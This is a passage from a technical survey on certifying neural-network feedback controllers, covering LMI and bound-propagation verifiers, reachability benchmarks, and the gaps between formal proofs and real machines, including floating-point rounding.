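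Even a network made only of tanh or ReLU layers can be too large to certify. The LMI for a whole network has a row and a column for every neuron, so 3,000 neurons give a matrix with about nine million entries. Wang and colleagues tested networks with 50 neurons per layer on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The full LMI worked for 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, but ran out of memory at 80 layers.

The network's part of this matrix is mostly zeros because each layer connects directly only to its neighbours. One method uses this sparsity to replace the large constraint with smaller overlapping ones. In these tests, it gave the same bounds as the full LMI but also ran out of memory at 80 layers.

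The simplest way to handle much larger networks is to apply the small-gain test using a single Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a difference between two inputs. This discards most of the information about how the network interacts with the plant. Wang and colleagues instead decompose the problem so that the final LMI depends only on the widths of the last two layers. They use fast Lipschitz algorithms for the earlier layers and alternate between updating different parts of the certificate. The procedure can return "unknown" even when a certificate exists.

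The decomposition worked for a network with 5,000 layers and 250,000 neurons. The table compares upper bounds on how much the loop amplifies differences in a disturbance, so lower numbers are better. The first two rows use a synthetic plant with five states.

| Network | Full LMI | Decomposition | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers of 50 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 5,000 layers of 50 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
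| Spacecraft docking, two hidden layers of 256 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

These networks are much larger than Junnarkar and colleagues' certified controller, which has 16 tanh units, but their task is easier. The slope constraint [0, 1] allows zero gain, so a certificate based only on that constraint requires the rest of the loop to be stable already. The synthetic plants are stable by themselves, and in the docking example an LQR controller stabilises the plant while the network adds a correction. The results prove that a very large network does no serious harm to these loops, but not that the same method could certify a network that has to stabilise a plant alone.

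### Designing networks that fit

Designers can avoid many of these problems by choosing the architecture with the certificate in mind. The simplest option is to add a small network to a certified linear controller. For example, if u = -2x + n(x) controls the plant x' = x + u, the closed loop is x' = -x + n(x), which is stable for any network with n(0) = 0 whose slope stays strictly between -1 and 1. This slope limit keeps the controller's total gain between 1 and 3, even if a much higher gain would work better.

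Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues allow larger corrections but guarantee less. Apart from the limits on the command, one of their designs is

u = -Kx + N(x) - N(0) - N'(0)x

where K is the LQR gain, N is the network and N'(0) is its slope at the equilibrium. The last two terms cancel the network's value and slope at zero, so the controller behaves like the LQR there no matter how badly training goes.

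Farther away, the network can still destabilise the plant. With K = 2 and N(x) = -tanh(3x), the controller is u = x - tanh(3x), and the plant x' = x + u diverges from every starting point beyond |x| = 0.43. The linear controller u = -2x would stabilise it from every starting point. The architecture allows this divergence, although training should normally prevent it.

In their experiments, this structure reduced performance only slightly. The first task was to control an unstable fluid-like equation with 64 states, using networks with five hidden layers of 32 tanh units. The new designs were about as accurate as standard networks and trained in less than eight minutes. They stabilised all 100 simulations in each trial, while only the most accurate standard networks did so. By the rule of three, 100 successes show only that the failure probability is below about 3%.

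The fixed-wing aircraft was harder to stabilise. Most standard networks failed in at least some simulations, and some of the new designs also failed from distant starting states. In an example flight where one of the new designs succeeded, its cost was 0.95% above the optimum, compared with 36.44% for the LQR. A guarantee that covers more than a neighbourhood of the equilibrium can reduce performance more. For example, Junnarkar and colleagues' certified network earned about a quarter less reward than the networks without a guarantee.

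Revay and colleagues parameterize recurrent equilibrium networks so that every parameter setting gives a network with stable memory and, if required, a chosen limit on its gain. Training therefore needs no separate check of these properties. But a stable network can still form an unstable loop with the plant. For example, the controller u = -0.5x does not stabilize the plant dx/dt = x + u.

A classical design closes this gap by giving the network only prediction errors. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the command is u = -0.7x + v, where v is the network's output. A model predicts each new state, and the network receives the difference between the measurement and the prediction. If the model is exact, this difference contains only outside disturbances. The network's output then never affects its input, so any stable network gives a stable loop.

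If the real plant is x⁺ = 1.3x + u, the prediction error is 0.1x and the network is part of a feedback loop again. The state obeys x⁺ = 0.6x + v, which amplifies v by at most 2.5, so the path from the network's output back to its input has a gain of at most 0.25. By the small-gain test, the loop is stable if the network's gain is below 4. A recurrent equilibrium network can guarantee such a limit, but the engineer must still know how much the model may differ from the real plant.

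## Verifying the network itself by splitting and bounding

Verification by splitting and bounding works with the network's actual weights, whereas a quadratic constraint describes each activation function only roughly. A program computes bounds on the requirement over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the requirement holds, the program cuts the box into smaller ones and computes bounds on each. This is branch and bound, which μ analysis applies to boxes of parameters, but here the boxes can also contain states and disturbances.

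### Carrying bounds through the layers

The simplest bounds are intervals. The program starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. The bump example shows how badly this can go. With h = 0.5 the bump is harmless, because the loop x' = (-1 + s(δ))x is stable whenever s stays below 1. With ε = 0.0001, the network computes

s(δ) = 5,000·[ReLU(δ - 0.2999) - 2·ReLU(δ - 0.3) + ReLU(δ - 0.3001)]

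For δ between -1 and 1, each ReLU output ranges from 0 to about 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats the three outputs as independent, so it allows the first and third to be at their maximum while the second is zero. The resulting bounds on s, -7,000 and 7,000, are too loose to prove anything.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses every activation between two straight lines. For a ReLU unit whose input v lies between a and b, there are three cases:

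- If b ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If a ≥ 0, the output is exactly v.
- Otherwise, the output is at least αv, for any α from 0 to 1, and at most b(v - a)/(b - a).

The two-layer controller with limited commands, u = ReLU(2 - ReLU(2x + 1)) - 1, drives the plant x' = x + u. To show that V = x² decreases for x between 0.2 and 0.9, we need x + u < 0 there. Interval arithmetic bounds u between -1 and -0.4, which only guarantees that x + u lies between -0.8 and 0.5.

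For the linear bound, we start at the output and substitute backward. The inner unit is active throughout this range, so it outputs exactly 2x + 1. The outer unit's input is then 1 - 2x, which lies between -0.8 and 0.6, so its output is at most (0.6/1.4)(1.8 - 2x). Therefore

x + u ≤ 0.143x - 0.229

which is at most -0.1. One pass proves the requirement, and by symmetry it also holds for x between -0.9 and -0.2. Every trajectory that starts within 0.9 of zero therefore comes within 0.2 of it. Closer in, both units are active and u = -2x exactly, so the state converges.

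We used the upper line because the outer unit's output enters x + u with a positive sign; a negative sign would have required the lower line. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, makes these substitutions automatically, with about as much computation as a gradient takes. It sets the slopes α to tighten the bound. It also has linear bounds for tanh, sine, softmax and products of signals, all valid over a bounded box. We can therefore combine the plant's equations, the controller and V into one expression, including some of the components for which quadratic constraints work poorly.

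Linear bounds alone aren't enough for the bump. Over the whole range of δ, even the best choice of α only narrows the bounds on s to ±4,550.

### Splitting until the bounds decide

If we cut the range of δ at the three kinks, every unit is either on or off throughout each piece, and the linear bounds become exact:

| Range of δ | Active units | s(δ) for h = 0.5 | Bounds on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 to 0.2999 | none | 0 | 0 |
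| 0.2999 to 0.3 | first | 5,000(δ - 0.2999) | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.3001 | first and second | 5,000(0.3001 - δ) | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.3001 to 1 | all three | 0 | 0 |

So s never exceeds 0.5, and the loop is stable for every δ.

With h = 2, the same four pieces give bounds of 0 and 2, and substituting δ = 0.3 into the network confirms the failure.

In a deeper network, the kinks are harder to locate, so a program usually just halves boxes. For the harmless bump, it starts with the interval from -1 to 1. After each cut, it verifies the half without the bump immediately, because s is exactly zero there, and only the other half needs another cut. The program completes the proof after 13 cuts, having computed bounds for 27 boxes.

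For h = 2, if the program also tests the centre of every undecided box, then after 12 rounds it tests δ = 0.300049, where s is 1.02 and the loop is unstable. It finds the failure with 13 tests, while random sampling needs about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

A sound bound covers every point in the box, so the program can't discard a box that contains a flaw, however narrow the flaw is. Further cuts then narrow down its location.

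α,β-CROWN tries cheaper methods first. It begins with projected gradient descent, which may find a counterexample quickly. If that fails, it computes one set of bounds without splitting, and only then starts to cut. It continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown". This is bound to happen when a requirement holds or fails by exactly nothing. With h = 1, for example, the upper bound in the box around the peak stays at 1 or above however small the box becomes, and repeated halving never tests δ = 0.3 itself.

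### Why the work can explode

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) describes a simple way to prove that trajectories move closer together. If the proof fails on a box of states, the program halves every side, which makes 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n state variables. The bounds become exact as the boxes shrink to points, but the number of boxes can become enormous. If the proof succeeds only once each side is an eighth of its original length, a plant with two state variables needs 64 boxes, one with six needs 262,144, and one with twelve needs about 69 billion.

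Cutting one side at a time often avoids much of this work. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose the side. The first is to cut the longest side. The second is to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. They usually prefer the second, although it doesn't always help.

A narrow flaw doesn't necessarily take much computation to find, even in many dimensions. Suppose a flaw occupies 1/8,192 of the range of each of six parameters, and the bounds are tight enough to verify every box that doesn't touch it. Thirteen halvings per parameter then isolate the flaw, producing about 157 boxes in total. The number of boxes grows very quickly when the bounds are too loose over much of the domain. It also grows quickly when the requirement holds by only a small margin along a whole surface, such as the edge of a region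 of attraction, because small boxes then have to cover the surface.

The program can also split on the state of a ReLU unit, assuming it is on in one case and off in the other. The number of cases then depends on the number of undecided units instead of the number of inputs, which helps with large inputs such as images. But 20 undecided units can produce about a million cases. For controllers that take only a few measurements, splitting the inputs is usually more practical.

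*BernBRS* (2026), a method for networks with polynomial activations, limits this growth by splitting several neurons together. Dividing the range of each of p neurons into low, middle and high parts would give 3^p combinations. *BernBRS* instead treats the low and high parts of the first neuron's range as separate cases and splits the second neuron only where the first is in its middle part, and so on. This makes at most 2p + 1 cases, or 11 instead of 243 for five neurons. However, most of these cases restrict only some of the neurons, so they may need further splitting to tighten their bounds.

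Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the hardest cases.

### Checking a region or following trajectories

Engineers use these bounds for two kinds of proof about a closed loop. The first checks a certificate over a region of states, using a suitable function V that someone must supply beforehand. No trajectory can leave a bounded sublevel set where V decreases, so a condition on a single step covers all future time.

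The other kind computes reachable sets. The program starts with a set of initial states, bounds where they can be one step later, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. This needs no Lyapunov function, and it can check properties such as whether a robot reaches its goal within six seconds without hitting an obstacle. The guarantee covers only the given initial states, and only up to the final time. It extends beyond that time if, for example, a computed set lies entirely inside the initial set and the loop's equations don't change with time, because the same argument then repeats forever.

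*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) proves safety for all time differently, for continuous-time linear plants with ReLU controllers. It uses Nagumo's condition, which requires that the velocity never point outward on the boundary of the safe set. For the controller with limited commands, x' is -0.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.1 at x = -0.9. Both velocities point inward, which proves that a state starting between -0.9 and 0.9 stays there, but not that it converges to zero. With more state variables, the boundary consists of whole faces, and the proof has to cover every point on them.

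Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, also aim to prove safety over unlimited time. They start from a proof that the plant stays safe under any command within certain state-dependent limits, then verify that the network's commands always stay within those limits.

Reachable sets are harder to keep tight, because each step adds to the error of the last. Suppose a loop rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. A square of initial states stays the same size, but an upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the program draws a new box after each step, the computed set is 32 times as wide as the true one after ten steps. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

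Better set representations reduce the error. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, so it can represent a rotated square exactly. A Taylor model describes the current state by a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, note that Taylor models suit the plant and zonotopes suit the network. But each conversion between them loses information about how the variables depend on one another. Analyzing the loop requires these conversions in every control cycle, and the accumulated error can soon make the result useless. Their method combines the two representations to reduce this loss.

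### Training the controller and certificate together

Finding V by hand is impractical for larger loops, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues published a method that trains a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together and verifies the result with α,β-CROWN. In 2025, Li, Zhong and two colleagues added a procedure that enlarges the region during training. Both methods prove stability for a known plant.

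This work also provides test problems for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A verifier must prove the stability condition on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The plant is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor, so the proofs apply only to the approximation.

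*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) adds disturbances and unknown dynamics. It uses α,β-CROWN for everything the model describes exactly and quadratic constraints only for what is unknown. The plant is a half-metre inverted pendulum whose motor can produce at most 2% more torque than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller has eight ReLU units and two memory states, so the closed loop has four states.

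They run two tests. In the first, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the torque limit acts on the pendulum. They use a storage function V, which generalises a Lyapunov function by allowing a disturbance to increase it. The verifier must show that no permitted disturbance pushes the state out of a sublevel set of V, and that at each step

V(x⁺) - V(x) ≤ γ²d² - |e|²

where d is the disturbance and e contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Adding this up over time limits the total deviation in terms of the initial state and the total disturbance. With γ = 100 the limit is very loose. A constant disturbance at its maximum of 0.075 newton metres could cause an average deviation of 7.5, which is more than a full turn if all of it is in the angle. The proof that the state stays in the sublevel set is therefore the more useful protection.

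In the second test, an unknown error w adds to the motor's torque and can be up to 25% of the commanded torque at each instant. The error may be nonlinear or change with time. It equals 0.25 times the command times an unknown number between -1 and 1, and the verifier treats this number as another input to split.

The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity, in rad²/s, and the total computing times.

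| Method | Area with disturbance | Time (min) | Area with 25% torque error | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, V trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, both trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change of verifier. With the same controller and V, the certified area is 51 times larger in the first test and about 7.5 times larger in the second. The LMI has to replace gravity's sine term, the torque limit and the ReLU units with quadratic constraints, while α,β-CROWN bounds them directly. But the factor of 51 may exaggerate the weakness of LMIs, because the comparison kept V fixed. That V came from a design without a torque limit, and the LMI might have certified a larger area with a different quadratic function.

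Training then adds 52% in the first test and 35% in the second. Junnarkar and colleagues note that uniform samples can miss thin regions where the condition fails, so they also train on the worst points that projected gradient descent finds. After training in the first test, gradient descent found no counterexamples in an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN certified 12.5 of it. The verifier therefore leaves little of that area uncertified for this choice of V, although the pendulum may also recover from states outside the area.

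The areas include every combination of angle and angular velocity that is safe for at least one value of the controller's memory, so the guarantee applies only if the memory starts at a suitable value. The designer can arrange this because the controller measures both angle and angular velocity.

### Gaps in the pendulum proof

The proof covers an Euler approximation of the pendulum's motion, in which each step of 0.01 seconds adds 0.01 times the current rate of change to the state. A computer can run the controller in exactly these steps, but a real pendulum moves continuously. With the published parameters, the uncontrolled pendulum's fastest-growing deviation increases 26.9-fold in one second, but only 25.5-fold in the Euler model. Because the model pendulum falls slightly too slowly, a pendulum that starts near the edge of the certified region, where the motor is barely strong enough,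 could recover in the model but fall in reality.

The error in one step is small, so a slightly smaller region may well be safe, but the published proof doesn't show this. One remedy is to bound the error of each step and treat it as another disturbance. Another is to prove that V decreases in continuous time, which α,β-CROWN can do by bounding the gradient of V.

Junnarkar and colleagues also leave out a small ball around the origin, where the inequalities have no margin. The ball contains all points where the squared size of the state, disturbance and torque error together is below about 0.001, so its radius is about 0.03, or 1.8 degrees if the whole deviation is in the angle. For the model without a disturbance, the proof shows that the state gets this close to upright, but not that it comes to rest there. The limit on the total deviation isn't fully proven either, because small violations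 of the inequalities inside the ball could add up over many steps.

A separate local proof could close this gap. Linearisation won't work for a ReLU controller without biases, but an LMI with sector bounds would be a natural choice because these bounds hold arbitrarily close to the origin.

The last gap is in how the researchers choose the box that α,β-CROWN searches, which has to contain the whole sublevel set. They randomly sample points with V at or below the threshold, take the extreme values and add a small margin. If the samples miss a thin spike in the sublevel set, any part of it outside the box goes unchecked, and a trajectory could escape through it even though verification succeeded.

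This is easy to repair, because V is a quadratic function xᵀPx multiplied by a factor that a network computes. In the first test, the factor is always at least 0.5, so every state with V ≤ ρ satisfies xᵀPx ≤ 2ρ. These bounds define an ellipsoid, and its bounding box has an exact formula. This box would contain the whole sublevel set, but it would be larger than the sampled one, so verification would probably take longer.

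### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs that compute reachable sets for loops with neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of CROWN with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. The 12 benchmarks have plants with up to 12 states and networks with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

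The programs settle most of the benchmarks, often within seconds. The table shows some easy cases and the hardest ones. A time in the table means the program verified the requirement.

| Benchmark | Plant states | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
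| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 227 s (smaller initial set) | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The number of states doesn't explain which cases are hard. CORA verified the 12-state quadrotor in 33 seconds, but no program verified the four-state docking problem. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with an initial set one-hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

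The cart benchmark is hard because error accumulates over many control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the position and angle must be within 0.001 of their targets from 8 to 10 seconds, which is at least 400 steps after the start. CORA succeeded only on an initial set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

The docking spacecraft must obey a speed limit that increases with its distance from the target. The failures seem to occur because the spacecraft can start very close to this limit. At the worst corner of the initial set, its speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, a margin of under 2%, so even a small overestimate looks like a violation. When JuliaReach halved the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much wider margin, it verified the requirement in about 7 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues instead attribute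 the failures to the nonlinearity of the limit.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard network, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for it instead of 640.

The airplane controller and the "more robust" double-pendulum controller both violate their requirements when every uncertain initial value is at its upper limit, so one simulation is enough to find a violation. The pendulum labels are misleading, because the "more robust" controller faces a stricter requirement. CORA follows such a simulation with a reachability calculation from the failing state, because numerical error in the simulation could have produced a false alarm.

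A verdict also depends on how the program models the benchmark. The single pendulum's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three programs verified it. immrax models the controller as acting continuously, and it found a real violation in that version of the loop. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, and the requirement covers all of them. The programs instead used a fixed rule to choose one. For one initial climb rate, the loop is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but unsafe if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Verifying the loop only for the middle acceleration therefore proves much less than the benchmark requires.

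The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and harder plants in future rounds.

### Taylor polynomials

For smooth networks, higher-degree polynomials can follow a trajectory more closely than straight lines can. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) insert a trained network into a spacecraft's equations of motion and approximate the spacecraft's later state by a fourth-degree polynomial in its initial state. They estimate the polynomial's error and halve the set of initial states wherever the estimate is too large. With a fourth-degree polynomial, halving a small interval reduces the maximum error about 32-fold. They then bound the polynomial on each piece with interval arithmetic.

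The method can also stop the calculation at an event instead of a fixed time. In the first example, a spacecraft has to meet a target, and the calculation stops at its closest approach. The network has five hidden layers of 32 units with sine activations. The initial positions fill an area of 110 by 300 metres, which the method divides into 35 pieces. The calculated bounds meet the requirement for position and velocity on 30 of these pieces, which cover 92.2% of the area.

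The second example is a flight to Mars that takes about 1,114 days, and the requirement limits the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars on arrival. The method needs 478 pieces, and a large part of the initial set fails. In some directions, even a tiny deviation from the planned start lands in a piece whose bound exceeds the limit. Evans and Armellin suggest that such a controller may need retraining, which is sensible, although the method doesn't prove that the failing pieces are unsafe.

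The pieces that pass aren't proved safe either. The method estimates the polynomial's error by fitting an exponential curve to the sizes of its coefficients and extrapolating to the next degree. This works when the coefficients shrink regularly, but it can miss a narrow flaw. Replace the triangular bump with the smooth function

s(δ) = 2e^(-((δ - 0.3)/0.0001)²)

and expand it around δ = 0. All coefficients up to degree four are practically zero, so the estimated error is practically zero too. The method would accept the whole range without a single cut and report that s is zero, although it reaches 2 at δ = 0.3.

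A certificate needs a proven bound on the error. Taylor models provide one by carrying an error interval through every operation. For smooth networks, Entesari and Fazlyab's *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* derives another by working through the layers to find a constant L that limits how quickly the network's curvature can change. A second-degree Taylor polynomial around the centre of a box is then wrong by at most Lr³/6 at distance r from the centre. For the smooth bump, L would be very large, so the program would keep splitting boxes until it reached the flaw.

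## What a certificate assumes about the real system

A certificate is a theorem about equations. To conclude that a real machine won't fail, an engineer needs four further premises:

1. The uncertainty set contains the real plant.
2. The requirement covers everything that counts as a failure.
3. The computation behind the proof is sound.
4. The controller that runs on the machine, including its timing, matches the one in the proof.

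If any of these is false, the theorem may still be true, but the machine can fail anyway.

### The uncertainty set and the real plant

Engineers choose uncertainty sets partly from measurements and partly by judgement. For a high-performance aircraft, much of the uncertainty is in the aerodynamic data, which come from calculations and wind-tunnel tests of limited accuracy. Bates, Mannchen and colleagues add in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* that models of sensors, actuators and hydraulics leave out some nonlinear effects because they are unknown or would make the model too complex.

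Martin, Winkler and Belien, in *Towards New V&V in AOCS/GNC for Industrial Efficiency*, list the ranges that Airbus used for MetOp-SG, the successor to the MetOp weather satellite. The ranges are 10% for vibration frequencies and most masses, and 20% for moments of inertia. The solar array's angle ranges over a full turn, so only the other ranges could be too narrow. Engineers on the original MetOp put the typical uncertainty in a solar array's frequencies at 20% to 30%. μ analysis can't show whether 10% is enough for MetOp-SG, because that depends on how well Airbus knows the new array.

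Setting a parameter's range by measuring a sample of machines brings back the sampling problem, although it seems more objective. Suppose an engineer measures the growth rate a on N machines from one production line and uses the range from lowest to highest. The next machine's growth rate is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1, so it falls outside the range with probability 2/(N + 1). With 99 machines, this is 2%. If the plant has 20 independent parameters and the engineer sets each range this way, the next machine has at least one parameter outside its range about a third of the time.

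An engineer would have to measure about 47,000 machines to be 95% confident that the measured range for a single parameter excludes at most one machine in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would directly support a limit of one in 10,000 on the failure probability, with the same confidence. Engineers can instead measure fewer machines and widen the range, but how far to widen it is again a matter of judgement.

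Model validation, which compares measurements with the uncertainty set, can show that the set is too small but not that it is large enough. Suppose the set contains every plant x' = ax + u with a between 0.5 and 1.5. If the state of an uncontrolled machine grows from 0.1 to 0.6 in one time unit, a must be about 1.79, so the set doesn't contain this machine. If the state grows only to 0.3, a is about 1.10, which is within the set. But a machine measured while its motor is cold could give the same result even if a rises to 2.1 once the motor is hot, and the controller u = -2x can't stabilise the hot machine.

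Even the refutation assumes a limit on disturbances. With a = 1.5, a constant disturbance of about 0.065 also takes the state from 0.1 to 0.6, so an engineer could keep the range of a and allow larger disturbances instead.

Some checks only compare one model with another. Martin and colleagues compared their linear-fractional model with linearised versions of a nonlinear simulator at random parameter values, and the responses were indistinguishable. This catches modelling mistakes well, but not errors that the simulator shares. A known difference between the model and the real system can matter too. For example, the certified cart controller's margin for a rigid rod doesn't cover the flexible one.

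Every simulated test also relies on a model and assumed parameter ranges, so none of this favours simulation over proof. Making the uncertainty set too large may reduce performance, but it doesn't make the guarantee false. Tests on the physical machine don't need a model, which is the strongest reason to keep doing them.

### What counts as a failure

A requirement can omit something important. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example requirement for a neural controller that lands a spacecraft on an asteroid. The controller must bring the spacecraft to an altitude of 1 kilometre, give or take 5 metres, with a relative speed of at most 15 metres per second. It must meet the speed limit in at least 95% of scenarios when the initial mass is uncertain by 5%. A spacecraft could meet this requirement above the wrong side of the asteroid. The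 share of scenarios that meet the speed limit also depends on how likely each mass in the range is, which the requirement doesn't specify.

Translating a requirement into software can introduce further errors. The asteroid in this example, Psyche, has an irregular shape, so Origer and colleagues trained a second network, with 56 parameters, to represent the surface 1 kilometre above the ground. Any error in this network moves the surface at which the analysis checks the spacecraft, so a tolerance of 5 metres means little without a bound on that error.

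In another of the researchers' examples, a racing drone has to fly through a square gate. The analysis follows each flight to the plane that contains the gate and then, to simplify the problem, discards the flights that missed the gate. The results therefore describe only the drones that got through.

Stability isn't a complete requirement either. Engineers who clear a military aircraft for flight also check how it handles, including whether the pilot's corrections could sustain or amplify an oscillation. They may also accept an unstable motion if it doubles in size slowly enough for the pilot to correct it.

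The best argument for formal requirements is that anyone can read them and notice, for example, that horizontal position is missing. An automated test also needs a pass criterion, which can have the same gaps. A person watching a flight test may recognise a failure that nobody thought to write down, but only if it happens during the test.

### Rounding and solver tolerance

Most verifiers and LMI solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Solvers also accept constraints that are violated by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a solver could accept V = x² as proof that the loop x' = 10⁻⁹x is stable, even though V' = 2 × 10⁻⁹x² is positive and the state grows.

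In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced false guarantees of this kind for image classifiers using MIPVerify, a verifier that is sound and complete in theory. For each image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier only just declared that no small change could alter the classification. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. From there, they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel at a time and looked for an image that the running network misclassified.

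Attempts to cause misclassification with 64 images on five implementations of the same network operations succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a faster convolution method with larger rounding errors, misclassified 32 of the 64 images.

Jia and Rinard chose images on the edge of misclassification, so their experiment doesn't show that a typical guarantee is false. The verifier CROWN uses looser bounds, which acted as a safety margin. In one of the two datasets, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network that fooled CROWN, and they warn against simply adding a small margin to an unsound result, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor.

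A better remedy is to check the result separately in exact arithmetic, which is often easy for a Lyapunov function. For example, the earlier proof with V = x₁² + 5x₂² uses only whole numbers, so it would hold even if a solver had made rounding errors while finding V.

A branch-and-bound proof takes more bookkeeping. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how a verifier can record its proof as a tree. Each branching is a case split, and each final case comes with a list of multipliers proving that it contains no counterexample. On the rising side of the harmless bump, for instance, a counterexample would have to satisfy

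s ≥ 1, s = 5,000(δ - 0.2999) and δ ≤ 0.3

Multiplying the last inequality by 5,000 and combining it with the equation gives s ≤ 0.5, which contradicts s ≥ 1. The checker only has to multiply and add fractions. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one such case grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

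The proof checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker in the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker for neural network proofs, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes recording every step in exact fractions. These methods look promising for ReLU networks, but *Incremental Certificate Learning* gives a worked example and makes no performance claims, so how much computation large networks would require remains unclear. If the plant's equations contain a sine, the proof also needs proven bounds on that function.

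### The network that actually runs

An exact proof about a network's intended weights may not apply to the network as stored on the machine. For the bump with h = 0.9999 and ε = 0.0001, s never exceeds 0.9999 in exact arithmetic, so the loop is stable for every δ. But the common 32-bit format can't represent 0.2999 or 0.3 exactly, and the stored values are slightly too far apart. At the stored number nearest to 0.3, the network outputs about 1.00007, and the state slowly grows.

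A verifier that reads the stored weights would find this failure. The order of operations is harder to account for. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like this in an image classifier as switches that made its behaviour depend on the hardware and software running it. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. On one graphics-processor setup, another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier configurations they tried missed the switch that responds to precision and the hardest of the three that respond to the order of operations.

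These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the risk is lower for an engineer who trains a small controller in-house. Still, the experiment shows that a correct proof about exact arithmetic doesn't by itself limit how far the running network can deviate from the proven behavior.

Rounding can also break an assumption in a stability proof. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A proof that assumes the function's slope stays between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't strictly apply to the code.

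Engineers usually treat rounding error as a disturbance of limited size, as they can with the error of a camera and its network, but they still have to prove the limit. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for the running network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that network. Matching these is difficult on a graphics processor, because scheduling and merged operations can change the result, as *TAO* (2025) explains. It is more realistic for a small controller that runs fixed code on one processor.

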